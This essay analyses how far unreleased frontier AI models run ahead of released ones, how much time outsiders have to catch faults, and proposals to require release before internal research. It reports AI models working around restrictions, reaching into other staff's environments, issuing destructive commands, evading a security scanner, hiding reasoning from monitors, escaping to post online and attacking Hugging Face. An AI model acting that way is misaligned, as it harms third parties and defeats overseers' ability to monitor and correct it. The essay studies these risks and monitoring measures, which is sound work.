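If outsiders have to wait for release, a speed-up of about 1.7 (12 divided by 7) leaves no spare time. With these values, outsiders could be too late even without a dramatic acceleration in research.

This result depends on L and R staying the same while research speeds up. If AI made release and regulation faster by the same factor, the spare time would shrink but never become negative. At s = 2 it would be two and a half months. So the argument requires that developers adopt AI quickly and that institutions adopt it slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that most institutions adopt new technology slowly supports the second premise.

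Slow adoption can even shorten the window, because some faults may show up only when a great many people use a model. The more slowly people adopt it, the later they find such faults, and the developer keeps building successors in the meantime. Suppose the point of no return is still 12 months of ordinary progress after internal use begins. At s = 1, a first warning sign two months after release leaves three months to spare, while one six months after release comes a month too late.

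This reversal applies when the point of no return depends on progress inside the company. For harms that grow with the number of users, slow adoption also lengthens D, so the reassuring argument holds.

Outsiders may also learn about a model before its release, in which case the information lag replaces L. An information lag of one month is realistic, since outsiders learned of Mythos Preview at most 42 days after internal use began. In the table, a one-month lag adds three months at every speed. But outsiders also need to learn of the warning sign, which can take longer. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed one incident with an internal model at least 10 weeks after it happened. An information lag of 10 weeks would leave less than a month to spare at s = 2.

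Even if outsiders learned of the warning sign on the first day, they would have only one month to spare at s = 3 and none at s = 4. To have more spare time, they would have to respond faster or somebody would have to slow the research.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies to outsiders, but a developer can correct its own model without them. If its managers needed only one month to respond, they would have three months to spare at s = 3. A negative result therefore means that correction depends on the developer. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

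The formula also treats the first warning sign as clear. Some of the warnings about Agent-4 come from tools that try to detect suspicious thoughts inside the model, and these tools are known for false alarms. If people spend two months arguing about whether a sign is real, they have two months less to act on it.

The speed-up will probably change during the window. Stix and colleagues expect sudden jumps each time a company replaces its research model with a better one. If they are right, a calculation based on the initial speed overstates the time left. Limits on computing power, however, reduce the speed-up. A side note in *AI 2027* estimates that algorithms account for about half of past progress and computing power for the other half, so algorithmic progress at 4 times the normal rate roughly doubles overall progress, which corresponds to the table's row for s = 2.

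Theft does not fit the formula well, because D measures distance in progress and a thief's timetable doesn't depend on how fast the developer's research is going. The fictional theft of Agent-2 took less than two hours. The formula fits best when a misaligned model shapes its successors, because each new generation brings the point of no return closer.

AI might also help people correct mistakes. Stix and colleagues note that Google DeepMind expects AI systems to eventually do the vast majority of the cognitive work in AI safety. If safety research sped up as much as other AI research, developers could find and fix faults sooner, but they would be relying on the same kind of model they were checking.

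Finally, the formula counts the release lag only as lost time, although developers spend some of it testing the model. Releasing the model earlier would let regulators and independent researchers examine it sooner, but it would also give criminals earlier access.

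## Whether to correct models inside the company or release them first

Tests before use never catch every fault in a model, so some appear only once people use it. OpenAI and Anthropic have argued for starting with a small group of users whom the developer can watch closely. Others want the public to try a model before the developer uses it to build the next one. A developer that relies on internal use looks for faults during the time before release. If a rule required release first, outsiders could look for them before the model influenced its successor.

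### Limited use under close watch

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, makes the fullest argument for finding faults internally. It describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's tests missed this behavior, which appeared only when a limited group used the model under monitoring. OpenAI paused access, improved the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a developer should also start with a few users, monitor them and be ready to stop.

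OpenAI first turned the failures into new tests. Its engineers found that models forgot instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer. They also built a monitor that reviews a whole series of actions, because a model can split a forbidden action into steps that each look harmless. The monitor can halt the work and prompt the user to review it, and the user can let it continue if the alarm was false. Finally, the engineers replayed tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards.

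OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and that it saw no serious evasion in the several weeks after access resumed. This is limited evidence that internal correction can work. OpenAI gives no counts, replayed only a small set of tasks, and notes that the model might not misbehave the same way twice. OpenAI itself also decided which of the remaining failures were minor. In one of these, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out.

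Close monitoring also works only if staff can see what the model is doing. In one OpenAI case, the model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was evading a security scanner. Developers may not be able to count on such openness. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given the people monitoring them a cover story. Her sources are anonymous, and she doesn't report how often this happened.

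Anthropic's reasons for releasing Mythos Preview slowly had more to do with how outsiders might misuse it. Drafts of its announcement leaked in March 2026, after a misconfigured system made nearly 3,000 internal documents public. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), Anthropic described the model in the drafts as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities and predicted a wave of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. It planned to start with a small group of customers, who would evaluate the model for cybersecurity work, and then widen access gradually.

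Under a plan like this, a developer can vet and watch a few customers more easily than millions, those customers can repair their software before attackers get a similar tool, and the developer can build safeguards against misuse in the meantime. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to wait. The drafts described the model as very expensive to run, and the company wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. An outsider would have found it hard to tell how much of the delay was due to caution.

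Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, cites a post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of its lead, which he put at several months, by waiting four months, until June, to release Mythos. By the end of November, Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic's own staff could start safety work on a new model as soon as the company approved it for internal use, and an experimental rule kept the model out of capabilities research for only 14 days. A model could therefore help build its successor before its own public release.

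### What became of iterative deployment

In 2023 OpenAI gave the public a larger part in finding mistakes through a policy known as iterative deployment. It would release gradually stronger models, learn from how people used and abused each one, and apply the lessons to the next. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in an essay that February, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that gradual releases would give people and governments time to adapt while the stakes were still low. He added that OpenAI would change its plans if the dangers of release, such as helping malicious actors, came to outweigh the benefits.

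The policy never required release before internal use, since OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The policy's strength was that many different people would try each model. Suppose a fault appears once in every 100,000 sessions. A small group of staff running 10,000 sessions would have about a 10% chance of seeing it, while the public would meet it about 100 times in 10 million sessions. Somebody would still have to recognize the fault and report it, and if it were dangerous, it could do harm each time.

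By mid-2026, the strongest models were going to a few approved customers first. Tech Trenches' *Amodei and Altman Got the AI Gate They Wanted*, another opinion piece, describes OpenAI's June 26 release of GPT-5.6 to reportedly about twenty organizations. The US government had approved each one individually under an executive order described in its own text as voluntary. Altman said this should not become the norm.

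OpenAI still defended iterative deployment in its July article, but it used the phrase to mean gradually widening access to an internal model. The developer still learns from how people use the model, but it chooses who those people are.

Outsiders can find faults in an unreleased model too, but mainly when it harms them. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, announced on July 16 that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

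### Patel's proposal to release before research

On December 2, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed a stricter version of the waiting period that Amodei had just suggested. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, he argued that no company should use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Eight days earlier, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* had similarly proposed that companies use only publicly released models for internal research and development. Brinton thought the rule would make AI progress more visible and cool the race between companies without costing them much revenue.

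Patel's rule would not require a company to release every model, or to release any model as soon as training ended. He wants companies to take the time to make a model honest and helpful, and to build safeguards that stop it from helping users with biological weapons or cyberattacks. He also accepts that a released model might refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to build their own successors during the 90 days. The public version could differ from the one researchers use. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research only if it had also released Fable, its public counterpart.

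Patel addresses the objection that some models are too dangerous to release because a determined user will eventually trick one into helping with a weapon, and the monitors will miss it. He replies that a company with safeguards this weak should be even less willing to let the model build its successor. He compares doing so to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because it is too dangerous for the park. A hidden fault in the model's work could affect its successor, which would be able to do everything the current model can and more.

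He also claims that a company ready to use a model for research would already have done all the safety work that release requires. If its monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, he argues, they can't be trusted to notice a group of agents corrupting the training data for later models.

Patel expects such a rule to let companies improve alignment by learning from public use, make the public and governments aware of what AI can do, make it harder for the leading company to concentrate power, and ease the race between companies. He thinks that without it the gap between internal and public models will grow, partly because preparing a release takes work that slows research.

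The rule would add time where the previous section's formula showed too little. In that example, outsiders needed three months to respond once they could examine a model. The rule would give them ninety days before the model could help build its successor, however long the company had taken to release it. But the rule covers only one kind of internal use. It would not prevent the theft of a model's weights or stop a company from testing an unreleased model. OpenAI was running such a test when its model escaped its restrictions to post a result on a public website.

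### Where the subset claim holds

Patel's subset claim combines misuse and loss of control, which Amodei treats as separate problems. Amodei writes that misuse depends on the safeguards a developer builds and how it tests them. Loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it is willing, or required, to hold the model back.

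| | Misuse by strangers | Misalignment during internal research |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | A user with harmful aims | The model's own conduct |
| What monitors must recognize | A harmful request that may look like ordinary science | A harmful pattern in days of code, data and experiments |
| Main safeguards | Refusals, filters and checks on customers | Better training, restricted access and review of whole tasks |
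| Cost of a false alarm | A customer doesn't get a legitimate answer | An employee has to check the work before it continues |

A model that has no harmful aims but will help anyone with a persuasive enough story might be safe among vetted researchers and very dangerous among millions of strangers. Its developer would have to fix this before release but might not need to before using the model for research, so the problems to solve before release are not strictly a subset of those to solve before internal research.

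Strangers can still influence a model that only trusted staff use, because the model also reads what strangers write. In the website incident, staff had told OpenAI's model to post its result only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The model instead followed the instructions posted by the public project. Those instructions were harmless, but an attacker could write harmful ones.

Conversely, a model might refuse dangerous questions from the public but get around its limits when it works alone for days. This is compatible with Patel's claim, since he expects research to require additional safeguards, but it means a successful release would not show that a model was ready for research.

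Some developers may also want to study a model because it is unsafe. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* paraphrases OpenAI as reserving the right to keep using models it knows are misaligned for safety research, in constrained environments and with trusted users. Patel's rule could permit this if safety research did not count as building a successor. Someone would then have to decide where safety research ends, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic makes that decision itself under its 14-day rule.

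Patel's point about monitors is stronger than the subset claim. Sabotage by a capable model could well be harder to spot than a request for help with a weapon, so failing to catch such requests would be a bad sign. But inside its own company, a developer can cut a model off from the internet, read everything the model does and put up with many false alarms. A monitor that fails across millions of strangers' conversations might be good enough for a few hundred closely supervised tasks.

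Whether internal use stays that small is therefore crucial. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, which put Anthropic's internal use at roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. If that is right, Anthropic uses Claude about half as much as all its customers combined. That is too much work for people to read closely, so the company has to depend on automatic monitors, as it does with the public. Patel's comparison fits research at this scale much better than it fits the limited trial that OpenAI described.

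### Replies to the proposal

AdamYedidia, who posted a response on LessWrong a day after Patel's essay, found it very convincing and supported the amendment, though he would prefer to stop frontier progress altogether. He made the case without relying on the subset claim, arguing that release and research are both risky but release is much less so. A company should therefore release first, and if it can't convince itself that release is safe, it should not do the research either.

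He was less convinced that 90 days of trouble-free public use would be strong evidence that a model was safe for research. Patel's own proposal gives good grounds for this doubt. If the public version refuses to do AI research, the public will never see how it behaves in that work. If it also has more safeguards than the internal version, a trouble-free release may show only that the safeguards work. The evidence would be incomplete but still useful, because customers who give the model long programming tasks could discover that it ignores instructions or tries to get around restrictions.

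The rule would also create mixed incentives. Companies would have a strong reason to build good safeguards, because they could not use their best model for research without releasing it. But the 90 days would start only at release, so each extra month of testing would delay research by a month. A company under pressure might release too early. It could also price the model so high that few people tried it, which would be easy to justify for a model as expensive to run as Mythos Preview.

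A regulator could guard against this by checking a model before release and defining what counts as publicly available. Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block models. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that regulators with this power could avoid contested judgments, given the state of the science, but he thinks giving it to them is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

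Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally, and whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Patel would agree, but Anthropic has not accepted his conclusion that release should come first.

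The most serious objection concerns foreign rivals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They learn partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held back releases for longer, China would have less to learn from, and the American lead would probably hold or even widen. By the same reasoning, requiring companies to release their best models would help China keep up.

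Patel answers that released models could refuse to do advanced AI research. That would make it harder for a rival to use the model as a researcher, but not to distill it, because the rival could train its own model on the released model's answers to ordinary questions. A rule requiring release would give rivals little extra help if companies were going to release their models anyway. Rivals would gain much more if companies would otherwise keep their strongest models to themselves, and so would outsiders trying to find faults.

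Secrecy would not stop rivals from learning either. ChinaTalk also lists stolen weights, smuggled chips, researchers' blog posts and conversations at parties among the ways Chinese companies catch up. OpenAI's model publicly posted a better method for training a small language model. OpenAI quickly took the post down, but six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

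## How far unreleased models run ahead of released ones

The effect of Patel's rule depends on how far unreleased models are ahead of those the public can buy. It would be small if developers released each model soon after their staff began to use it. Developers don't publish the size of this lead, but outsiders can estimate it from how long a company keeps a model to itself and how much progress it makes in that time.

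### Six models and their dates

Companies rarely announce when internal use begins, so outsiders usually infer it from a later event, such as a result the model produced or a pause in its use. In the table, "by" marks the latest date internal use could have begun, and "unknown" means no account discussed below gives a date.

| Model | First known internal use | First outside knowledge | Limited release | General release |
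|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | March 2023 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | By March 27, 2026, through a leak | By March 27 to a few test customers, April 7 to partners | Never, but a new model of the same class followed in June 2026 |
| OpenAI's long-horizon mathematics model | Unknown, by May 2026 | May 2026 | Unknown | None by late July 2026 |
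| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown, by August 7, 2026 | By August 7, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | Within days of September 3, by OpenAI's plan |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown, by September 28, 2026 | By September 28, 2026 | Unknown | None; OpenAI shelved an October release |
| Anthropic's research model | By November 15, 2026 | November 20, 2026 | Unknown | None by November 24, 2026 |

The date for GPT-4 comes from Stix and colleagues' figure of six months between internal use and release.

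Mythos Preview has the fullest record. Anthropic announced it 42 days after internal use began, but leaked drafts revealed it sooner. By March 27, when The Decoder updated its report, Anthropic had confirmed that the model existed and that selected customers were already testing it. Outsiders therefore learned of the model at most 31 days after internal use began. In March, though, they had only Anthropic's own description of a "step change" in ability, and the detailed test results came in April.

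The length of the release lag depends on what counts as the same model. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October 21 post in which Amodei defended Anthropic's record. He wrote that the company first had its "Mythos-class" models in February and made them generally available only in June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. According to its system card (Anthropic, 2026), the June release was a new large language model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The public never got the earlier Mythos Preview and waited about four months for a model of its class.

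The dates for OpenAI's models are less certain. Transformer identifies the model that OpenAI paused for misbehavior on long-running tasks as the one that made headlines in May for its mathematics. By that account, the public learned of the model's abilities about two months before OpenAI disclosed, on July 20, that it had paused the model.

Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reported that on August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of the company's own risk scale. OpenAI also paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter controls. Staff must have been using Astra by then, so internal use began at least 27 days before limited release and may have begun much earlier. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that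 the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

Anthropic's research model became known when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced on Friday, November 20, that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had reached the result late the previous Sunday, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. Mills describes the model as an unreleased "research" version of Claude.

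Anthropic may have been using the model for much longer. On August 10, its *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) credited "an unreleased research version of Claude" with progress on a related problem. Nothing published so far shows that this was the same model, but if it was, Anthropic had been using it for at least 102 days when Alpöge made his announcement.

### From months to ability

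Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimated that the best score had recently been rising by about 15 points a year. The scores of OpenAI's flagship models rose 17 points in 13 months, from 150 for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

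Suppose that a developer's best released model is always the one its staff were using L months earlier. The capability gap is then the progress the company made in those L months. At 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month, this gives:

Capability gap = 1.25 × L × s

Here s is the pace of progress inside the company, compared with Epoch's trend.

| Release lag | Gap at the usual pace | Gap at twice the pace | Gap at three times the pace |
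|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.25 points | 2.5 points | 3.75 points |
| 2 months | 2.5 points | 5 points | 7.5 points |
| 4 months | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points |
| 6 months | 7.5 points | 15 points | 22.5 points |

At the usual pace, a four-month lag puts released models 5 points behind unreleased ones, less than a third of the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. If progress were three times as fast, the same lag would put them 15 points behind, close to that whole step. The public would then be using models a year of ordinary progress behind those available to the company's staff.

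Tech Trenches reports that METR, after studying Anthropic, estimated that the company's models were improving at about double their earlier pace, though the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Over a four-month lag, that range implies a gap of 6.5 to 15 points on Epoch's index. The conversion is rough because METR's finding covers well-specified tasks at one company, while the index covers models from the whole industry.

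The public index shows no such acceleration. A later Epoch reading, with data to September 2026, has it rising about 14 points a year. Both results could be right, because outsiders can score a model only once they can test it. If the rate of progress inside a developer doubled today and its release lag was four months, the index would start to rise faster four months from now. METR may also have measured a kind of progress that affects Anthropic's own work more than it affects the index.

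The formula is based on smooth progress, but the gap jumps when staff start to use a new model and shrinks when the company releases it. A single model can also bring more progress than a few months of the trend would. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of Epoch's index, which includes tests that are not public. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the newsletter writer thezvi points out that the scores followed a clear trend line until Mythos Preview came out above it. He attributes much of the jump to size, since Anthropic had worked out how to train a usefully larger model than its earlier ones.

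The technology writer Ramez Naam compared the same results with those of other companies' models. In his view, Claude had gone from substantially behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead, so Mythos Preview was a jump for Anthropic but an ordinary step for the industry. Ryan Greenblatt, another commentator, doubts that the comparison means much. thezvi accepts it but thinks Claude's own trend is the one to watch.

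If Naam is right, the public missed less during those months than Anthropic's jump suggests, because OpenAI's released models were close behind. A government might have learned most of what AI could do from those models. But it could not have learned from them whether Anthropic's staff were relying on a model with a hidden fault. For that purpose, the relevant gap is between a developer's own internal and released models.

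Part of the gap may also remain after release. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, so the version most customers use is weaker in that field.

### Models that may never be released

More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios, for a story published on November 24, 2026, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Insiders disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed.

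If companies never released their strongest models, as some people suggest, outsiders could still use them through products for particular fields, such as science, mathematics and business. The release lag would then be indefinite, and the public would see the models' output but could not test the models themselves.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and mentioned the delayed training of a recent model. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson said whether some models will stay internal permanently.

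With so many sources, it is hard to doubt that the debate is real. The sources are weaker evidence about the size of the gap, because "far more powerful" is given without a test score and the people most worried about a model may be the most willing to talk to a reporter.

Mathematics provides better evidence, since anyone can check a proof without access to the model that helped write it. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where certain points, called zeros, of a mathematical function lie. Mathematicians had proved it for at least 41.6% of the zeros, and Anthropic reported in August that Claude had raised this to 67.2%. The company did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the whole hypothesis, but 97 days later Alpöge believed he had one.

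An Anthropic researcher who claims AI helped solve the Riemann hypothesis published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, verified the code on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications. Anthropic declined to comment. The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a proof, called the announcement historic but warned that the journey to real understanding would be long and difficult.

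Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't show how far the unreleased model is ahead of released ones. Anthropic had released two upgraded models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, six days before Alpöge reached his result. A fair comparison would give those models the same problem, computing power and expert help. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the achievement is due to the unreleased model and how much to a specialist who spent months working with it.

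### What pushes companies to release

A developer earns nothing from customers on a model it hasn't released. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and he called the recent delays to its internal and commercial launches "costly". Anthropic went public on November 19, and its prospectus warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors.

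Competition makes waiting to release a model more expensive, because the developer's lead shrinks in the meantime. Suppose a model is six months ahead of its rivals when staff first use it. If the company releases it at once, it has six months to sell something nobody else offers, but if it waits four months, it has only two. With a three-month lead, a four-month wait would leave nothing. Amodei thinks the wait for Mythos used up much of Anthropic's lead but not all of it, which fits the six-month example better than the three-month one.

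According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The statement came about four months after models of the Mythos class became generally available, and more than seven months after Anthropic's staff started to use Mythos Preview. The open-weight lag therefore looks much shorter to customers than to the developer's own researchers.

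One skill is a narrow basis for a general estimate. According to Mathur, Amodei estimates that Chinese models are six to 12 months behind American ones, while ChinaTalk estimated six to seven months. Still, once criminals can download a model that is good at cyberattacks, withholding another model with the same skill protects people less, and customers have less reason to pay a premium for that second model.

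Releasing a model adds to this pressure, because Chinese developers learn from American models' answers. A company that kept a model secret would probably lose its lead more slowly than the example above suggests.

People who work with unreleased models also want to talk about them. Alpöge got his result just before Anthropic's stock market debut and messaged Amodei that night to ask about announcing it. He published the day after the listing and wrote that he "just could not live if I waited even longer". His eagerness shortened the information lag to five days after the result but did not shorten the release lag.

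### Patel's forecast

Patel expects the gap between the best internal and external models to grow in both calendar time and ability, because the drawbacks of release are increasing and the benefits are shrinking.

Part of the burden of releasing a model is practical. The company has to build misuse filters and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud providers, and involve its lawyers and communications staff. It also has to train the model for tasks its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides or animating videos. All of this takes effort away from research.

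Anthropic limited access to Mythos to roughly 50 partners, and its system card attributed the restriction largely to the model's cyber skills. Large models are also expensive to serve, and Anthropic's leaked drafts described Mythos that way. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether talk of danger was a cover story for a shortage of computing power. The restriction could reflect both the model's cyber skills and a shortage of computing power.

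Patel also expects public hostility. He thinks AI systems that can do some office jobs from start to finish are a year or two away, though he notes that no such automation appears in the data yet. After that, each release might threaten another group of workers and provoke governments, while research done in private would attract less attention. He also argues that a company would expect to earn much more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling slightly more usage of its current models.

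Events in 2026 support him only in part. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and by late November Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. But both companies cited safety, and neither said it was keeping a model for its own research. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. It also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Delaying a model for staff as well as customers need not widen the gap between internal and released models.

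Patel's argument about incentives applies most strongly to a company with a large lead, and in 2026 the leading American companies were only a few months apart. A company would also need investors willing to pay for research while it kept its best products off the market. Models that write research code could also write filters and interfaces, which would reduce some of the work of releasing a model but wouldn't speed up cloud partners or regulators.

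Competition only forces a company to match what its rivals sell, which weakens this reply. A company can keep its customers while selling its second-best model, as long as its rivals do the same. If every leading developer held back its strongest system, each would face less pressure to release, and the main challenge would come from open-weight models several months behind. Developers would still release models to earn revenue, but this would not close the gap between their released and unreleased models.

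Patel's forecast about ability is also easier to defend than his forecast about time, because the gap in ability can grow while the lag stays the same. To keep the gap at 5 points, a company would have to cut a four-month lag to two months if the pace of progress doubled, and to about 40 days if it tripled. Anthropic took 42 days to give even its partners access to Mythos Preview.

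## How much internal models speed up AI research

The capability gap and the time outsiders have to respond both depend on how fast research moves inside the developers. A company's models might speed up its research by a fixed amount, or the speed-up might keep growing if recursive self-improvement is strong enough. Economists have worked out the conditions under which it would keep growing, and the developers have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does.

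### When progress feeds on itself

Economists studying this use "software" to mean everything that improves AI apart from more computing power, such as algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. When a developer's software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty.

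Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the condition in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organization. Progress accelerates if each doubling of cumulative research effort yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. The number of doublings it yields is called r, so the condition is r > 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, break r into three parts:

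r = λα / β

- λ is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and less than 1 if they duplicate each other's work.
- α is the weight of thinking in research, as opposed to computing power for experiments.
- β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before. If λα is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the sixth takes about 22 days when r is 1.2, about 9 days when r is 3.6, and more than a year when r is 0.4.

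Those three values are Davidson and Houlden's median estimate and the two ends of their range. They think progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating, at least at first. They also expect r to fall as software approaches its efficiency limit. They estimate that this limit is a millionfold to ten-quadrillionfold improvement away, but admit that the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

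Their estimates start from the day a company fully automates AI research, meaning it could replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They expect software progress to run at 2 to 32 times its 2020–2024 pace from that day, with a median of 8. Like *AI 2027*, they attribute half of past AI progress to software, so a factor of 8 would mean roughly four times the usual overall pace. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of ordinary progress would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. The estimates describe a possible future, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have automated its research to this degree.

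### Whether computing power sets a limit

AI systems can supply research ideas and code, but the ideas have to be tested, and large experiments need chips. Davidson and Houlden hold computing power constant and assume that more thinking can always partly substitute for more chips, for example through better choice of experiments. If it can't, adding more AI researchers soon stops helping.

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits total output, however much of the other there is. The table shows how much research effort would rise if a company had more researchers but the same computing power. The equal weights on the two inputs are only illustrative.

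| How well thinking replaces computing power | 10 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| Partly (σ = 1) | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 4.3 times | 30 times | None |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from data on staff, wages, chip prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which means that thinking and computing power can easily replace each other.

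They then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. Researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's biggest, and those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that no amount of thinking can replace experiments.

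Whitfill and Wu can't tell from their data which version is right. They had 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They assumed that every company always spent a third as much computing power on research as on training, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. A different ratio wouldn't matter if it stayed constant, but a changing one could badly distort the second estimate. Outsiders know very little about this ratio. Epoch AI estimated that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and that the rest went to experiments.

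People can also be the scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a range of tasks that all have to be done, some of which only humans can do. In its model, better technology gets more AI work out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks left to humans. It leaves out experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips for testing would stop the process.

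### A calculation with recent figures

Progress could start to feed on itself before AI research is fully automated. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (of METR), Althoff, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues (2026) derived a condition for this under the partial automation that exists now. They ask whether AI abilities would keep accelerating if a company added no people or computing power.

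They assume that each doubling of research effort eventually doubles software efficiency, and estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For this feedback loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort in turn, which means an increase of about 15% per point.

They then estimate how much each point has actually raised productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff surveyed in spring 2026 said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

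Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would come to only about 4% a point. The threshold is also uncertain. They assumed that software efficiency triples each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate by Epoch AI's Anson Ho that it increases tenfold. With Ho's figure and no other change, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. The threshold would rise if research effort has been growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the computing power it uses for internal coding suggests that it has, at least since early 2026.

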